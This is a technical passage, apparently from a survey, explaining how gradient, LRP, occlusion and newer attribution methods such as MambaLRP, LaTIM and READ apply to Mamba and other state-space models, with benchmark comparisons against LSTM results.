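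When they added slight noise to the sensor readings, the ranking of the readings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 for both methods. But when they trained a second LSTM from different random starting weights, the two networks' rankings had a correlation of only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The scores may still be faithful, because the two networks may rely on different sensors. Even so, the low correlations are a reason for care with the sentiment LSTM results, which all come from a single trained network.

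## The same methods on state-space models

Transformers replaced LSTMs in most language work, but recurrent models have since returned in a new form. The best known is Mamba, a selective state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. It reads text one step at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, so its running time grows in proportion to the text's length. "Selective" means that each input determines how much old memory the model keeps and how much new content it adds, which is what an LSTM's gates do.

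### Mamba's memory beside the LSTM's

For one channel of a Mamba block, the update is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, u_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

and for an LSTM's cell it is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Mamba's state $h_t$ corresponds to the LSTM's cell $c_t$, despite sharing a letter with the LSTM's hidden state.

| Function | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
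| Keeps old memory | forget gate $f_t$ | $\bar{A}_t$ |
| Admits new content | input gate $i_t$ | $\bar{B}_t$ |
| New content | candidate signal $g_t$ | $u_t$ |
| Passes memory on | output gate $o_t$ | $C_t$, then a separate gate $z_t$ |

A single step size $\Delta_t$, computed from the input, controls both keeping and admitting:

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A) \qquad\qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

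With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds little of the new input. A step size of 2 keeps 14% and adds twenty times as much, if $B_t$ and $u_t$ stay the same. The update gate of a GRU links how much is kept to how much is added in a similar way. The match between $B_t$ and the LSTM's input gate is looser, because $B_t$ can be negative and so can change the sign of the input.

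Mamba also applies no tanh to its state, and its coefficients don't depend on the previous state. They depend on the current input and, through a short convolution, on the few inputs before it. Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \bar{A}_j\Big) \odot \bar{B}_t\, u_t$$

which has the same form as the sum for an LSTM's cell. Within one Mamba block, the terms are a much better guide to each word's contribution than they are in an LSTM. But a language model stacks dozens of blocks, and from the second block on, every $u_t$ and every step size can depend on all the earlier words. "Not" can therefore still change how the model admits "good", one block higher up.

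*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) unrolls two other recurrent language models, Griffin and RWKV, in the same way. Griffin has an explicit sigmoid input gate, and RWKV keeps a weighted average of past values whose weights decay with distance.

### Three places where relevance leaks

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They started from gradient×input and identified three components that break conservation.

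One is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by that input's sigmoid, $y = v \cdot \sigma(v)$. Gradient×input gives the input a relevance of

$$R(v) = R(y) + \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial y}\, \sigma'(v)\, v^2$$

and the second term shouldn't be there. At $v = 2$ it makes the relevance 24% too large. At $v = -2$ it reverses the sign, so evidence for the class becomes evidence against it. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(v)$ as a constant in the backward pass, and the relevance then passes through unchanged.

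In the recurrence, the gradient reaches the input both directly and through $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$, and the second route adds extra relevance. MambaLRP treats all three coefficients as constants. This is equivalent to signal-take-all, because the coefficients scale the relevance but receive none.

The third place where relevance is not conserved is the gate $z_t$, which multiplies the output of the recurrence at the end of each block. An ordinary gradient doubles the total relevance there, as it does at an LSTM's gates. MambaLRP instead splits the relevance equally between the two factors.

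A user can make all three changes by having standard software treat certain values as constants and then running gradient×input. On a 130-million-parameter model, this took 0.03 seconds per text, about the same as plain gradient×input, while integrated gradients with 30 steps took almost a second.

### Why the output gate gets half

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested these choices with a deletion test. They masked words in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest-scoring words and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted class's score. Random word scores give an area of about zero, and a larger area is better. The table shows the results on film-review sentences (SST-2) when they changed one rule at a time.

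| Backward pass, Mamba-130M | Area |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.978 |
| Ordinary gradient through SiLU | 1.943 |
| Ordinary gradient through $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ | 0.577 |
| Ordinary gradient through the output gate | 1.721 |
| No relevance for the output gate | 1.577 |

Holding the recurrence's coefficients constant matters most by far. At the output gate, the equivalent of signal-take-all did worst, behind even the ordinary gradient, which doesn't conserve relevance, so conservation is evidently not enough to make a rule good. The order was the same on images.

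This contrasts with the LSTM results, where the half-and-half rule did no better than chance in a deletion test, plausibly because Mamba's output gate is different. It is a SiLU of a weighted sum, so it has no upper limit, can be slightly negative and equals zero when its input is zero. Arras and colleagues' argument for signal-take-all depends on the gate never being zero, so it doesn't apply here. Mamba's gate behaves more like a second signal, so it makes sense for it to share the credit.

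### Results on text

The main comparison used Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four text datasets. The table gives the same area measure for the film-review sentences and for short biographies, which the model sorts into five medical occupations.

| Method | Biographies: 130M, 1.4B, 2.8B | Reviews: 1.4B, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04, −0.01, −0.04 | −0.11, 0.01 |
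| Gradient×input | 0.20, −0.63, −1.43 | −0.11, −0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.66, −2.30, −1.91 | −0.38, −0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.30, 1.07, 1.94 | 0.22, 0.32 |
| MambaAttr | 3.13, 3.01, 5.33 | 0.63, 0.34 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 2.22, 3.46, 5.31 | 0.96, 0.82 |
| MambaLRP | 3.91, 4.23, 7.08 | 1.25, 1.16 |

MambaAttr, an earlier method, treats the unrolled recurrence as a kind of attention and combines it with gradients. MambaLRP ranked first on all four datasets at every model size. Gradient×input was close to random on the reviews and clearly worse than random on the biographies with the two larger models, so its scores must often have had the wrong sign. Ding and Koehn had seen the same problem on a large LSTM.

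MambaLRP's lead over MambaAttr is harder to interpret. MambaAttr's scores are never negative, so its lowest scores mark words as irrelevant. MambaLRP's lowest scores mark words as evidence against the class, and removing those words first should raise the class score and increase the area. The gradient methods in the table are signed, so a lack of negative scores can't explain why they trail MambaLRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test occlusion, and they list the many model runs it requires as a drawback.

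The MambaLRP paper also uses its method to examine how far back in a text a small Mamba model draws information. With texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the ten most relevant tokens for each generated word were mostly near the end, but some were thousands of tokens earlier. In another test, a larger model had to find a passkey, 6300, in filler text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". It answered correctly, but according to MambaLRP it took the last digits from the room number. Changing the room number and rerunning the model, a form of occlusion, would check this directly.

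### Copying and translation

MambaLRP did less well in *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025), which trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so that the relevant source token for each copied token is known. MambaLRP scored 0.40 at identifying these source tokens, worse than the 0.5 that random scores get, while the paper's own method, also called LaTIM, scored 0.85 to 0.88. MambaLRP looks better when only the top of the ranking is considered. It recovered 20% of the right tokens there, about as many as two attention-based methods (19% and 22%), while LaTIM recovered 27% to 36%.

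LaTIM unrolls the recurrence and measures how much each token contributes to each layer's output. Pitorro and Treviso compared LaTIM's and MambaLRP's scores with hand-made word alignments for German–English translation. On the smaller model, MambaLRP had an error rate of 0.50. LaTIM's was 0.68 when it combined all layers, as MambaLRP does, and 0.46 when it used only its best layer. Picking the best layer gives LaTIM an advantage, and agreement with alignments tests plausibility. Pitorro and Treviso did not include plain gradients or occlusion.

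Their decomposition is only approximate, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. They therefore also trained a Mamba-2 model further with that activation removed, which makes the decomposition exact. Its translation quality was 83.3, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training and kept SiLU. Removing SiLU therefore barely reduced quality, at least in this model. Arras and colleagues made a similar simplification to the LSTM to suit LRP, but left its effect on accuracy largely untested.

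### Reading contributions from one forward pass

In *READ* (October 2026), Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues present a method that uses no backward pass. They tested it only on video, using VideoMamba, a Mamba model that splits each frame into patches and processes them as a sequence.

READ holds the recurrence's coefficients at the values they took on the given clip. The state passed to the classifier is then exactly the unrolled sum above, with one term per patch. READ converts each term into a score by measuring how far it points in the direction that raises the target class's score. It averages that direction over the change each block makes, much as integrated gradients average along a path. It also shifts some credit back to neighbouring patches, because the convolution has mixed them, and reduces the scores of patches whose contributions cancel. Finally, it adds the scores from all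 blocks. The unrolled sum is exact within a block, but READ ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones, so the final scores are an approximation.

The table gives results for the middle-sized model on three video datasets (Something-Something v2, Kinetics-400 and COIN, in that order). Each result is the area under the curve when the highest-scored parts are restored, minus the area when they are removed.

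| Method | Ranking whole frames | Ranking patches across the clip | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.081, 0.074, 0.138 | 0.217, 0.245, 0.265 | 994 ms | 2.97 GB |
| MambaLRP | 0.184, 0.139, 0.253 | 0.474, 0.547, 0.610 | 97 ms | 3.73 GB |
| READ | 0.154, 0.144, 0.298 | 0.390, 0.452, 0.547 | 88 ms | 1.98 GB |

READ clearly outperforms integrated gradients and takes a tenth of the time. Compared with MambaLRP, it does better on whole frames in two of the three datasets but worse on patches in all three. READ is only slightly faster than MambaLRP when both run on optimised code, which Trędowicz and colleagues wrote; the released MambaLRP code took 15 seconds per clip. The main saving is in memory, as a version of READ that processes one block at a time needs 0.32 GB and 116 milliseconds and gives identical scores.

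Position bias also appears here, but in a different form from the LSTM's vanishing saliency. VideoMamba's backward scan reaches the first frame just before the state goes to the classifier, so that frame has decayed least. On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of clips and READ did so in 28%, compared with 6% expected by chance. READ's rate is lower partly because it divides each frame's score by the square root of how much could reach the classifier from that position. If the classifier does depend more on the first frame, this correction hides that dependence.

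In one control experiment, Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model while fixing selected quantities at the values they had for another clip. Fixing the output gate alone made the model predict the other clip's class in about 90% of 40 pairs per dataset, while fixing the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ together did so in at most 2%. They take this as support for treating the gate as a fixed scaling factor. The result also suggests a weakness in that treatment, because a patch that influences the prediction by changing the gate gets no credit. The experiment fits better with MambaLRP, which assigns half the relevance to the gate.

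### Giving the selection a share

Two methods from late 2026 also credit the coefficients inside the recurrence. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, compare the model's run on an image with its run on a reference image, as DeepLIFT does. For a product of a gate and a signal that change by $\Delta g$ and $\Delta s$ from their reference values $g^0$ and $s^0$, their rule is

$$R_g = s^0 \Delta g + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\, \Delta s \qquad\qquad R_s = g^0 \Delta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\, \Delta s$$

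In the earlier example of a gate and a signal, DeepLIFT left 0.04 of the 0.40 change unassigned. The new rule assigns the whole change, 0.12 to the gate and 0.28 to the signal.

MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP in a deletion test that replaced pixels with the mean colour. With blurred pixels as the replacement, the difference disappeared. The two methods differ in more than how they treat the selection, so the result is only weak evidence that the selection should receive a share of the attribution.

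*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits products equally and works on text. It traces relevance through Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory with a retention gate and a write gate. On Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that combines this memory with attention, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace, a competing method, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

### Occlusion in a state-space model

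Mamba should, in principle, allow cleaner occlusion than an LSTM. Setting the step size to zero at a word makes $\bar{A}_t$ equal 1 and $\bar{B}_t$ equal 0, so the word leaves the state unchanged. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros still changes the state. The step size stays above zero, so the state decays, and the convolution still feeds in the preceding words.

Blocking a token from the recurrence isn't enough to remove its influence either. Parveen and Zia (2026) found this in *Certified, Not Explained*, using a one-block model that judges lung nodules on scans. Blocked tokens could still change the class scores by between 4.1 and 6.7. The change fell to exactly zero only when they also masked the tokens before the convolution and gave them no weight in the final readout. In a deep language model, one would presumably have to do this in every block.

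Little is known about how well occlusion scores work on such models. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies examine explanations of Mamba thoroughly. As of December 2026, no study appears to compare gradients, LRP and occlusion on text in Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM (a 2024 extension of the LSTM). The closest is by Liang and colleagues, who compare a perturbation method with AttnLRP on 13 text tasks. By one deletion measure, AttnLRP did better on seven tasks and perturbation on six. But they ran this comparison on Qwen3-8B, which uses attention and has no recurrent memory.

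### Which LSTM lessons carry over

Experiments on text, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, have shown both the weakness of plain gradient×input and the benefit of giving products their own backward rule. But no single rule is best for every product. Withholding relevance from the coefficients helped inside Mamba's recurrence and hurt at its output gate, so when explaining a new recurrent model, it makes sense to check what information each factor can carry before choosing a rule.

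Position bias also appears in state-space models, but so far it has been shown only on video. The forget-gate decay of LRP scores must also occur in Mamba, because holding the coefficients constant makes a term's relevance shrink by the same factors as its content. No one has yet tested whether this decay makes the scores for early words in long texts misleading.

Because of how MambaLRP treats $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$, it misses the effect of words that act only through a gate, but nobody has measured how often this matters in language. The lessons about occlusion are the least certain. Two words that repeat each other should still hide each other's effect, because occlusion compares outputs regardless of the architecture. It is still unknown how blanking a word disturbs a deep state-space model, or whether occlusion would rank words better or worse than MambaLRP there.
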